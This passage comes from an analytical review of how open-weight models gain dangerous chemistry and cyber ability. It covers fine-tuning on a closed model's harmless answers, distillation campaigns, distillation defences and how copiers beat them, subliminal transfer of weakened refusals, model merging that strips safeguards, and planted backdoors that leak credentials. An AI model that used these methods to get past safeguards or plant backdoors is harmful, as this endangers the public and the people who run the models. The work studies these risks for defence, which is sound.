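The keyword count agreed with the experts 75% of the time, only slightly more often than always choosing the longer answer, which agreed 72% of the time. Length was also better than keywords at predicting how strongly the experts preferred one answer. The keyword count rated the expert-checked procedures no higher than Llama's attempts. That comparison is somewhat unfair, as the team acknowledges, because the keywords came from models' answers, and the models were probably worse at these research-level tasks than at the weapons tasks.

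Anchored comparison is clearly better, but it still missed about half of the planted mistakes. Even among the crudest ones, such as wildly wrong temperatures, it caught only 72.6%. The expert check was also small. Chemists compared 120 pairs of answers, covering four of the eight tasks, and only 18 pairs set the fine-tuned Llama against the original. After the trial, the team shortened and reworded the judge's instructions, partly to address errors the chemists had pointed out, then tested the new version against the same chemists' ratings. Reusing those ratings could have inflated the new version's agreement with the chemists, but agreement rose only from 87% to 88%.

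The judge is also less consistent when the answers are close in quality. Across repeated runs of the same comparison, 76% of the judge's points agreed for Llama against Claude, but only 60% for one Claude answer against another. A fine-tuned model's score therefore becomes less certain as the model approaches its teacher in quality.

Longer answers tended to score higher under both methods, which could have produced a false result. Claude writes longer answers than Llama, and a model trained on Claude's answers learns to match their length. The team estimated that on one task, doubling the length of Llama's answers could alone have appeared as a gain of 44%. It therefore kept answers to about the same length in nearly all its experiments.

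### What the open models gained

All four open models improved when trained on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmless answers. Measured by anchored comparison, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, closed 24.7% of its gap to Claude. Llama 3.3 70B closed the most, 38.8%, and Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B fell in between. These percentages are relative to each model's own gap, so the larger Llama didn't necessarily gain more in absolute terms.

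Keyword counting gave Llama 3.3 70B a much higher figure, 61.5%. Vocabulary may explain part of the difference. The keywords came from a version of Claude, so a model trained to write like Claude would probably use more of them whether or not its chemistry was right.

Two baselines tested whether the closed model was needed. In one, each open model trained on questions and answers it had written itself, which should have helped if practice at answering chemistry questions were enough. In the other, the open models trained on school and undergraduate chemistry textbooks. Both baselines gave small gains or made the models worse, as measured by anchored comparison.

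The results for Llama 3.3 70B, all measured by anchored comparison against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were:

| Source of the training material or examples | Average gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Textbooks | −4.6% |
| Textbooks rearranged as questions and answers | −1.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmless answers, placed in the prompt without any training | 17.5% at best |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmless answers | 38.8% |
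| Claude Opus 4's harmless answers | 71.1% |

#### Better teachers

The 71.1% figure is the share of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Llama closed with Claude Opus 4 as its teacher. The team measured the gap to Sonnet, an older model, so that all the results would share a scale. In the invented example, an open model that rises from 1.5 to 2.9 closes 70% of the gap to an older model that scores 3.5, but only 40% of the gap to a teacher that scores 5.0. Llama therefore came close to a closed model from the previous year, but not necessarily to Opus 4.

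The PGR also varied widely between tasks. On one task, Llama did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a PGR of about 180%. If the average includes all eight tasks, the other seven averaged about 56%.

Still, when the team used successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI as teachers, each new release improved the same Llama model more than the one before. An attacker could get a better result just by repeating the attack with a newer teacher. The 2024 experiments on splitting tasks provided weaker evidence that better closed models give attackers more help.

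Training on more answers also improved performance. On some tasks, performance kept rising up to the largest set of answers the team tried, while on others it levelled off at a twentieth of that size. The team ran this experiment before introducing its length controls, so some of the improvement may come from longer answers.

#### How much the safeguards prevented

A closed system with filters to block this kind of chemistry rejected almost all of the team's original harmless questions, but training on answers it allowed still recovered 49.0% of the gap.

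To find out how much refusals protect against the attack, Kaunismaa and colleagues also trained Llama on harmful answers from a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for harmless answers collected in the same way. In their conference slides, they call harmless data about two-thirds as effective as harmful data. The 38.8% in the main experiment came from a different set of harmless questions.

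Someone who could ask an unguarded Claude the harmful questions directly would have 100% of the gap by definition, without training anything. If safeguards force this person to train Llama on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmless answers instead, they get 34% to 39% of the gap. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that safeguards prevent only a third of the harm. The team also removed everything about the substances in its tests from the harmful training data, so that Llama couldn't memorise the answers. An attacker would have kept that material, so harmful data would probably have an even larger advantage over harmless data in practice.

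Training an open model on harmless answers from Opus 4 beat training it on harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 71.1% to 50.9%. Using a newer teacher can therefore matter more than getting harmful answers out of an older one.

### Did the training teach new knowledge?

Fine-tuning could improve an open model's answers by drawing out latent knowledge, which the model already has but doesn't use well, or by teaching it chemistry it never knew. If fine-tuning only draws out latent knowledge, a developer could weaken the attack by filtering the subject out of the original training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology. But if it teaches new knowledge, a closed model's answers could restore some of what the developer removed.

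#### Style and subject

The simplest explanation would be that Llama learned to imitate Claude's style and the judge liked it. To test this, the team trained Llama on Claude's answers in several subjects, all similar in length and layout. The figures below include their standard errors:

| Subject of the harmless answers | Average gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Making compounds, in the branch of chemistry closest to the tasks | 33.7% ± 3.6 |
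| Other topics in the same branch | 28.6% ± 4.9 |
| Biology | 16.9% ± 4.1 |
| A different branch of chemistry | 11.2% ± 3.5 |
| Making compounds, in that different branch | 7.4% ± 3.4 |

The benefit drops sharply outside the closest branch of chemistry, so style can't be the main cause. Biology helped more than a neighbouring branch of chemistry, but one of the team's eight tasks turned out to be mostly biological, which inflated biology's result. Some tasks also call for laboratory skills that many sciences share, such as working safely or checking that a sample is pure.

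The research newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) calls the narrow range of useful subjects somewhat encouraging, because a provider might only need to restrict a few abilities. Kaunismaa and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. But the useful branch of chemistry is large and has many industrial and medical uses. Blocking only the branch's questions about making compounds might not achieve much, because the difference between the top two rows is within the margin of error.

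#### Examples without training

The clearest sign of latent ability comes from an experiment that involved no training. The team put some of Claude's harmless answers into Llama's prompt as examples and gave it the weapons tasks. Three examples recovered 15.4% of the gap, and fifty recovered 15.6%. Three answers about other compounds can't teach a model much chemistry, so Llama must already have been able to write somewhat better answers than it normally did. Casper and colleagues call such abilities "capability overhangs" and consider them poorly understood in open-weight models.

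The team didn't filter these answers by length, so some of the 15% may be due to longer answers. Even the full 15% is less than half of the 38.8% that fine-tuning achieved. The rest could still come from latent ability that takes more than a few examples to draw out, so the experiment doesn't prove that fine-tuning taught Llama anything new.

#### Correct methods gained and lost

For a more direct test, the team checked whether Llama's answers used a correct overall method for making the target substance. It sampled 40 answers for each of four tasks, before and after fine-tuning Llama on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmless answers.

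| Task | Correct method before | Correct method after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 23% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 11% |
| C | 100% | 100% |
| D | 16% | 17% |

Kaunismaa and colleagues consider the result for task B a concerning sign that harmless data can add knowledge of harmful methods to a model. But the rise was only from zero to about four answers out of 40, which could easily be luck. A model that produces a method in, say, one answer out of 25 would give no examples of it in 40 tries about a fifth of the time, so a score of zero doesn't prove that the model lacked the knowledge. The fall on task A, from about nine answers to none, is harder to explain by chance. On this evidence, the training more likely disrupted some specific knowledge than added any. Language models also determined which methods were correct, by extracting them from strong models' answers.

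The team then gave both versions of Llama the correct method and asked them to write the full answer. The fine-tuned version generally used the method as well as or better than the original, with large differences on two tasks. This suggests that fine-tuning made the model better in general at working out practical details.

Results on harmless tasks fit this explanation. On 20 research-level procedures unrelated to weapons, Llama's average score rose from 0.81 to 1.41 after the same fine-tuning, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.75. By the PGR formula, Llama recovered about 30% of the gap, not far below its 38.8% on the weapons tasks. Before its refusals were removed, Llama scored 0.87, so fine-tuning did much more than repair the damage from removing them.

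The most likely explanation is that Llama became better at writing chemical procedures in general, and this carried over to harmful ones. Training drew out some ability Llama already had, and may also have taught it new skills. The experiments provide little evidence that Llama learned specific weapons knowledge from Claude's harmless answers. Running the attack on models with filtered training data, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, would be a better test, because the experimenters would know what the models had never read.

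In their slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues ask whether the attack works in fields that depend more on knowledge, such as biology. It may work less well there if it mainly improves the open model's general skill at writing procedures. They also suggest unlearning or planted false facts as possible defences for open-weight models, though neither did well in tests by Tamirisa's and O'Brien's teams.

### Was the public-information baseline strong enough?

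Kaunismaa and colleagues conclude from the textbook result that "frontier models may uniquely enable" this kind of attack, but their baseline is too weak to settle the question. If public information worked just as well, the closed model would add little to the danger.

The textbooks came to 14 million tokens and Claude's answers to 9.7 million, so the amount of text wasn't the problem. But the two sets of text differed in content as well as source. Introductory textbooks mostly explain principles, while Claude's answers were detailed step-by-step procedures, much like the answers the tests called for. A model trained on procedures will probably get better at writing procedures, whoever wrote the training text.

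The team partly addressed this by rearranging the textbooks as questions and answers, which still gave no significant gain (−1.7%, with a standard error of 2.7 points). This rules out the question-and-answer format as the explanation, but the rearranged text still contained introductory textbook material rather than laboratory instructions.

A tougher baseline would use public text of the same kind as Claude's answers. The team already had about 2,000 expert-checked procedures from a scientific journal, which it used to test its grading methods. Unless the researchers added procedures from other journals, this dataset would be smaller than Claude's, so they would also have to train on the same number of Claude's answers. Without that comparison, the experiments can't separate the value of a closed model from the value of good written procedures.

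The experiment also lacks a baseline with a stronger open-weight model as the teacher. In the team's own tests on harmless research-level chemistry tasks, DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, scored 3.9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.6. The team used answers from both models as references for its judge, so neither had an obvious advantage in the scoring. If DeepSeek-R1 had taught Llama as well as Claude did, safeguards on Claude would have made little difference to an attacker. An attacker with enough hardware might have skipped the training and used DeepSeek-R1 with its refusals removed.

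The open models in the self-training baseline learned only from their own answers, so the baseline doesn't cover this case. It supports the narrower claim that a model needs a better source than its own answers. Whether that source has to be a closed frontier model depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind at the time.

### From better text to real ability

The 100% mark on the PGR scale is the quality of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's written answers, and nobody tested whether those answers work. A PGR of 39% therefore doesn't measure how close a user is to a weapon, or how often the instructions would work compared with Claude's.

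If a procedure has many steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it, a moderate improvement in the text may do little for the chance of success. Take an invented procedure with 20 critical steps. The weak model gets each step right 80% of the time and the strong model 95%. A fine-tuned model that closes 40% of this gap gets each step right 86% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is

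$$0.80^{20} \approx 1\%, \qquad 0.86^{20} \approx 5\%, \qquad 0.95^{20} \approx 36\%.$$

The fine-tuned model has closed 40% of the gap in accuracy per step but only about 11% of the gap in complete success. Its chance of complete success is still about four times the weak model's. The example also assumes that nobody corrects the mistakes. An experienced chemist would notice many of them, so the text could be much more useful to an expert, who needs it less, than to a novice.

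A fine-tuned model can close a good part of the gap to Claude and still write much worse instructions than an expert would. In the grading test, published procedures scored 4.6 on harmless tasks. The fine-tuned Llama averaged 1.41 on tasks from the same journal. The team thinks the journal tasks are harder for models than the weapons tasks, so Llama's answers to the weapons tasks were probably better than that average suggests.

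A rating of a written answer is also weak evidence of what a person could do with it. The chemists in the trial only read the answers and estimated how useful each would be to a novice trying to carry out the steps. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people, and found that novices did much better on computer-based biology tasks with help from language models, often reaching expert level or above. The study did not show whether this carries over to a physical laboratory, where people also have to handle materials and equipment. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested neither people nor laboratory work, so their results are evidence of better written instructions and only indirect evidence of greater danger.

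This limitation also affects the comparisons between training methods, but less severely. If the judge misses the same share of mistakes in every model's answers, the ranking of the methods may still be right. The finding that Claude's answers helped more than textbooks is therefore more reliable than any estimate of what the resulting model would let someone do.

### The attack with newer models

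The models in these experiments are old. The open models date from 2024 and have at most 72 billion parameters, while the best open-weight models now have trillions. Claude Opus 4, the strongest teacher the paper singles out, came out in May 2025, and Anthropic has released several generations since.

The newsletter predicts that the threat will grow, since the attack improved with both better teachers and more data. The team gives a more conditional warning that if a frontier model far exceeds some dangerous level of ability, training on its answers could carry an open model past that level too, even if the open model recovers only part of the gap. For example, under the PGR formula, an open model at 1.5 that recovers 40% of the gap to a closed model at 3.5 reaches 2.3. If the closed model improves to 7.5 and the open model still recovers 40% of the gap, it reaches 3.9, which is higher than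 the closed model's earlier 3.5.

The assumption that the share stays the same is doubtful, because a weak model may not be able to absorb everything a much stronger one can teach. The experiments didn't test this directly, since they measured every teacher's effect against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same Llama model kept improving with stronger teachers, up to Opus 4, but the experiments don't show how far that could continue.

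Open-weight models have also improved without this kind of attack. If the best of them are only a few months behind closed models in chemistry, as Hugging Face estimates for some tests, they have less to gain from training on a closed model's answers. Fine-tuning a model with trillions of parameters also takes far more hardware than fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B. The attack might therefore be most useful to someone with modest equipment who wants a small model to perform like a large one, and that person could get the training answers from a large open-weight model instead of a closed one.

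Repeating the experiment with current models would answer much of this, but other researchers can't reproduce it exactly because the team withheld its exact tasks and keyword lists for safety reasons. They will have to write new tasks and check a new judge against experts, which cost the original team about $20,500 for 120 pairs of answers.

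## What passes between models through distillation, merging and modification

The elicitation attack in the chemistry experiments is a small, targeted form of distillation. AI companies distil on a far larger scale to build general-purpose models, and some then publish the weights. People also make new models by averaging the weights of existing ones, or by altering a downloaded model and passing it on. A new model can inherit abilities by any of these routes, but whether it also inherits refusals or hidden faults depends on the route.

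### Distillation by AI companies

Distillation is a standard technique that developers often use to make cheaper versions of their own large models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

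The requests concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which gave DeepSeek scores for training its own models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. Its post describes this evidence but does not include the underlying records or any response from the three companies. Fortune (2026) described the accusation as part of a long-running debate about what separates fraud from standard industry practice.

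In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers, with these totals for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai, also known as Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
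| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime. The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor basis for ranking. DeepSeek's daily rate, for example, was about half of Alibaba's average.

Not every exchange became a training example. According to Anthropic, Z.ai used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

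Three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It adds an official source to a claim that had come largely from competitors, but some of its details seem inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, although DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also list gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, among the models that Moonshot distilled.

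Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips. It argues that their progress depends in significant part on distillation, which would mean the restrictions work better than they appear to. The traffic it describes may well be real, but a count of exchanges doesn't show how much the resulting models improved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers.

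### Does the copy lose the teacher's safeguards?

In February, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to retain the original's safeguards. By September, it was saying without qualification that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. It published no measurements with either statement.

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers. Training on Claude's answers can't reproduce the account checks, filters and monitoring that run on Anthropic's servers. The student can learn to refuse requests if its training data contain refusals, but a developer that collects only successful coding answers gives it no such examples. The developer can also do its own refusal training before or after distillation, so weak refusals in the finished model may result from the developer's choices rather than from the distillation itself.

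Anthropic alleges that Z.ai distilled cybersecurity skills from leading American models before releasing its open-weight model GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models.

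Z.ai had said that it protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the effects of that training are in the weights. The tests by Fasano and colleagues are good evidence that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak, but they give no reason to think that distillation is the cause. An open-weight model made without distillation could have done just as badly.

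The same case suggests that a closed model's safeguards can block direct copying of a sensitive skill, at least until the copier finds a less protected model. Anthropic says that Z.ai first tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, which has stricter safeguards in that field, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, both of which they judged to be less well protected.

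Safeguards on outputs don't stop dangerous capabilities from passing between models indirectly. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the answers it was trained on contain little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures, but the claim is consistent with the results of elicitation attacks.

### Making answers harder to learn from

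If refusals and ordinary filters let harmless answers through, a provider could try to make those answers less useful as training data. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine versions of this defence. The student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on answers from the teacher, Qwen3-14B, to 10,000 questions about mathematics, programming and general subjects. The copier was naive and asked each question once, then used all the answers without filtering or changing any.

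Jiang measured how well copying still worked by dividing the student's score with the defence by its score without it:

$$\text{DE} = \frac{S(\text{student trained on defended answers})}{S(\text{student trained on undefended answers})}.$$

A value of 1 means the defence achieved nothing. Testing nine defences on three tests gave 27 values, and 26 of them lay between 0.93 and 1.03. The exception was 0.46, for mathematics when the teacher's reasoning was removed. The table gives the strongest version of each defence. Its last column gives the teacher's own mathematics score, as a measure of what legitimate users would lose.

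| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60% |
| Cutting answers short | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68% |
| Removing the reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

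Paraphrasing the answers did not stop the student model from learning from them, because a correct answer teaches the same thing in different words. Removing the reasoning more than halved the student's mathematics score but did not lower its programming score. Jiang suggests that a program already contains the logic of its solution, so the student can learn from the code alone.

The fall in the teacher's mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6% is strange, because the defence was supposed to remove only the working from answers the teacher had already written. Correct final answers should have stayed correct. The removal step may therefore have lost or damaged many of them. If so, the student trained partly on bad answers, and its score of 31.4% exaggerates the effect of hiding reasoning alone.

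The results for the other defences are also harder to interpret than they look, because Jiang chose a student that was already capable and the results table doesn't include its scores before training. A student that could already solve most of the programming problems would score well whatever the defence did to the teacher's answers. The near-perfect ratios could therefore mean either that the defences failed or that the student had little left to learn.

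The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. Jiang's experiment with wrong answers gives reason to doubt that this would protect much beyond conversational quality. However, the agencies' version would spare customers who aren't under suspicion, and a provider could corrupt more than 30% of a suspect's answers.

Commercial providers already use milder versions of these defences. OpenAI and Anthropic show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, but leave the final answer unchanged. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained student models on such summaries and found that the students still gained meaningful ability.

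#### Copiers who adapt

A real copier can discard the bad answers it collects and concentrate on the good ones. Allouah and colleagues treat this as a game between a provider, which must keep its answers useful to customers, and a copier, which decides how much weight to give each answer.

Let $\pi_{\text{rel}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the released model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $v(x,y)$ be the value of that answer as training material. If the copier can shift its attention only by a limited amount, its best choice is to learn from the answers in proportion to

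$$\pi_{\text{eff}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{rel}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, v(x,y)},$$

where a larger $\eta$ means a more selective copier. Suppose that half the answers are clear explanations with a value of 1 and half are gibberish with a value of 0. With $\eta = 2$, the explanations get $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much weight, so they make up 88% of what the student effectively learns from. The provider's best response has the same form with the sign reversed, making each answer rarer the more it would teach a copier. But a clear explanation is also what a customer wants, which limits how far the provider can go.

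Allouah and colleagues tested leading defences on two collections of mathematics problems. Students that weighted the answers in this way scored roughly 50% higher than those that didn't, so a defence that seemed to hold a student to 30% would actually allow about 45%. The researchers regard this as the minimum leakage, because their copier only reweighted answers it already had and asked no new questions. They also propose a faster defence. With it, generating answers takes 1.6 times as long as normal, compared with 2.9 times for the leading method. The leading method's advantage over this defence shrank considerably once the copier adapted.

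An even simpler adaptation can weaken a defense against distillation. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) re-examines antidistillation sampling, which adjusts the probability of each next token to make the text less useful for training. The method had originally lowered the student's accuracy by about 40%, with a 20% loss for the teacher, but it tends to leave repetitive passages in the text. When the researchers deleted these passages before training, the student's accuracy rose significantly, without any further queries to the teacher.

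Libon and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to call a defence effective without saying how many questions the copier may ask, how many different questions it has, and what the provider's interface allows. Without those details, a regulator or an insurer might accept a defence that had been tested only against the most careless copier.

#### Blocking the copier

Providers can also act on accounts and requests. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* claimed that new methods had reduced the data harvested by around 90% to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes these methods as limits on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage program that detects attempts to extract reasoning, and bans and usage caps for repeat offenders. Anthropic says that the false alarm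 rate is below 0.1% and that it has turned away significant revenue. Z.ai, which Anthropic again cited as a distiller, did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

These measures address something that *DistillGuard* left out, so its discouraging results don't apply to them. But only Anthropic can measure the reduction in extraction, and it can count only the extraction it detects, so the figures would also improve if copiers learned to avoid detection.

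The figures also refer mainly to Claude's reasoning. Even if Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 99%, about 1.5 million would remain, 150 times as many as Jiang's student model trained on. Cuts of this size could make it much harder to copy a model's general abilities, but they might barely affect someone who needs only a modest set of ordinary chemistry answers.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

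A company that distils a model can inspect the teacher's answers before training on them, but Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that inspection isn't always enough. In their best-known example, a teacher model that had been made to favour owls wrote only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those sequences also came to favour owls, though none of the sequences mentioned them. The researchers used the term "subliminal learning" for a student picking up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it.

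A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this can happen. Suppose that its answer to a harmless question is $a + b$, that its tendency to comply with harmful requests is $a$, and that both weights start at 0 in the teacher and the student. Someone then sets the teacher's $a$ to 1, which also changes its answer to the harmless question to 1. The student trains only on that question, so it has to raise $a + b$ from 0 to 1. Ordinary training moves the two weights equally, to 0.5 each. The student now gives the same harmless answer as the teacher, but its tendency to comply with harmful requests has also risen to 0.5, although it was never trained on one.

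This works because the teacher and student use the weight $a$ for the same two purposes. In a different model, willingness to comply might be $a - b$, and the same training would leave it at 0. Subliminal learning likewise seems to depend on the teacher and student sharing a base model.

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much loss of refusal passes from a teacher model to a student through distillation. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as teachers and suppressed each one's refusals to varying degrees by altering its internal states as it ran. They then trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the altered teacher's answers to up to 1,000 harmless questions, and a control student on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same questions. They gave the teachers and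 students 100 harmful requests and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each response was safe.

| Suppression of the teacher's refusals | Llama-2 teacher, unsafe responses | Llama-2 student, unsafe responses | Qwen2.5 teacher, unsafe responses | Qwen2.5 student, unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Mild | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
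| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The researchers express the result as a transfer ratio, the student's loss of safety as a share of the teacher's:

$$\tau = \frac{S_{\text{altered}} - S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{altered}} - T_{\text{normal}}}.$$

Here $S$ and $T$ are the students' and teachers' rates of unsafe responses. In the last row, the Qwen student has $\tau = (60-6)/(92-4) = 0.61$, and the Llama student has $\tau = 0.32$. The Qwen students became less safe step by step as the teacher did, while the Llama students barely changed until the teacher had lost nearly all its refusals.

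Guo and colleagues, among others, found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself. That doesn't explain these results, because the control students went through the same training on answers to the same questions, and their rate of unsafe responses rose by only one or two percentage points.

It is less certain that the signal was hidden. A teacher with suppressed refusals might also put fewer warnings into its harmless answers, and a student could learn that from the text itself. König and colleagues note that they didn't try altering the teacher in a random direction, which would have tested whether the effect comes specifically from suppressing refusal. The strongest setting made 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs incoherent, so they place more trust in the 0.25 from the setting below it. They tested only two models of seven billion parameters and used one automated judge.

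Hidden traits pass only between models that share a base model, so a Chinese developer that trains its own model on Claude's answers probably won't pick up Claude's hidden traits, good or bad. The risk is greater among models derived from the same base, since someone may use one altered Qwen model to produce training data for another. A person could check every line of that data, find nothing objectionable and still end up with a model that refuses less. König and colleagues leave open whether refusals would decline further over several rounds of such training.

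### Merged models

Merging makes a new model directly from the weights of existing ones, without any training data. The simplest method is to average them. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the same weight in two models with the same structure, the merged model has

$$w_M = \lambda w_A + (1-\lambda)\, w_B,$$

where $\lambda$ is the share taken from model A. People use this to combine, say, a model that is good at medicine with one that is good at programming. It usually works best when both descend from the same original, because their weights then still play similar roles.

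Averaging models' weights isn't the same as averaging their behaviour. In a hypothetical model, one weight sets how strongly the model recognises a harmful request, and another sets how strongly that recognition leads to refusal. The model refuses if the product of the two weights is above 0.6.

| Model | Recognition | Effect on refusal | Product | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
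| B, refusals removed | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Average of A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| C, safe | −1 | −1 | 1 | Yes |
| Average of A and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Half of the weights' values in the first merger come from a safe model, but the result never refuses. In the second merger, averaging two safe models produces an unsafe one, because the two produce the same behaviour with opposite weights. Two models with a recent common ancestor are unlikely to differ so completely. The first case is more realistic, since a person who merges several downloaded models may not know that one of them has lost its refusals.

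Microsoft and Nvidia warn companies in joint guidance that merging, fine-tuning or compressing an open-weight model can weaken its protections even when it performs its tasks as well as before, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A company that tests only whether a merged model does its job would miss the weakened protections. The warning includes no estimate of how often this happens, and the invented example shows only that it can happen.

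### Planted backdoors

The person who alters a model may also add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Qi and colleagues used a secret phrase as the trigger in 2023.

In newer demonstrations, the victim is the person who runs the model. Help Net Security reports that the security firm ProjectDiscovery used public data and a rented processor to plant a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. When the model encountered its trigger while working as a coding agent, it leaked the project's passwords and access keys. Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor in another kind of model by changing about 0.02% of its parameters.

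Both were controlled demonstrations by researchers. They matter for derivative models because ordinary testing is unlikely to include the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can look identical to a clean one. Microsoft and Nvidia therefore advise companies to check a model file's digital signature before testing the model's behaviour. The signature can confirm that the file is the one its developer published, but it can't reveal a backdoor that the developer added.

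Developers have often distributed models in a file format that can run other programs when someone opens it, and attackers have hidden malicious code in such files, according to F5 Labs research cited by Help Net Security. Such an attack harms whoever downloads the file and doesn't require any change to the model's behaviour.

### Altered models in use

Copies without safeguards can appear soon after a release. A Bulgarian news site reports in *Нов китайски AI модел показва опасен потенциал за откриване на слабости* that, in Anthropic's tests, one technique got past GLM-5.3's restrictions in every attempt without substantially reducing its abilities. It also reports that altered versions with the protections removed were online within days of the tests. This doesn't establish that anyone has used those copies in an attack, and defenders also have uses for them.

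Harm from altered image generators is better established. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, has reported since 2023 that offenders use adapted open-weight image models to create synthetic abuse imagery.

Harmful use of altered language models is harder to document. In its September report, Anthropic could describe espionage and extortion carried out with Claude because the requests had passed through its servers. The developer of an open-weight model has no such record, and an investigator who finds a fraudulent message or a malicious program often can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one.

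## How much danger open weights and model combinations add

Developers of open-weight models see little of how people use their models, so nobody can directly count the harm these models cause. Researchers instead try to estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and public information already allow. A model's marginal risk therefore depends on which other models people can use.

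### Marginal risk in a set of models

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of models already available, and $R(\mathcal{M})$ the risk of serious misuse given those models and everything in libraries and on the internet. The marginal risk of a new model $m$ is the risk with it minus the risk without it:

$$\Delta(m \mid \mathcal{M}) = R(\mathcal{M} \cup \{m\}) - R(\mathcal{M}).$$

A full measure of risk would count how many people attempt something harmful, how often they succeed and how much damage they do, but the chance that a single attempt succeeds is enough to show how the formula behaves. The invented task from the discussion of task splitting has a hard, harmless part and an easy, harmful part. A closed model does the hard part 90% of the time and always refuses the harmful part. An old open-weight model does the hard part 5% of the time and the harmful part 80%. A new open-weight model then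 becomes available that does the hard part 60% of the time and the harmful part 80%. The attacker uses the best available model for each part.

| Already available | New model | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Closed | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Old open-weight model | Closed | 4% | 72% | 68 points |
| Both open-weight models | Closed | 48% | 72% | 24 points |
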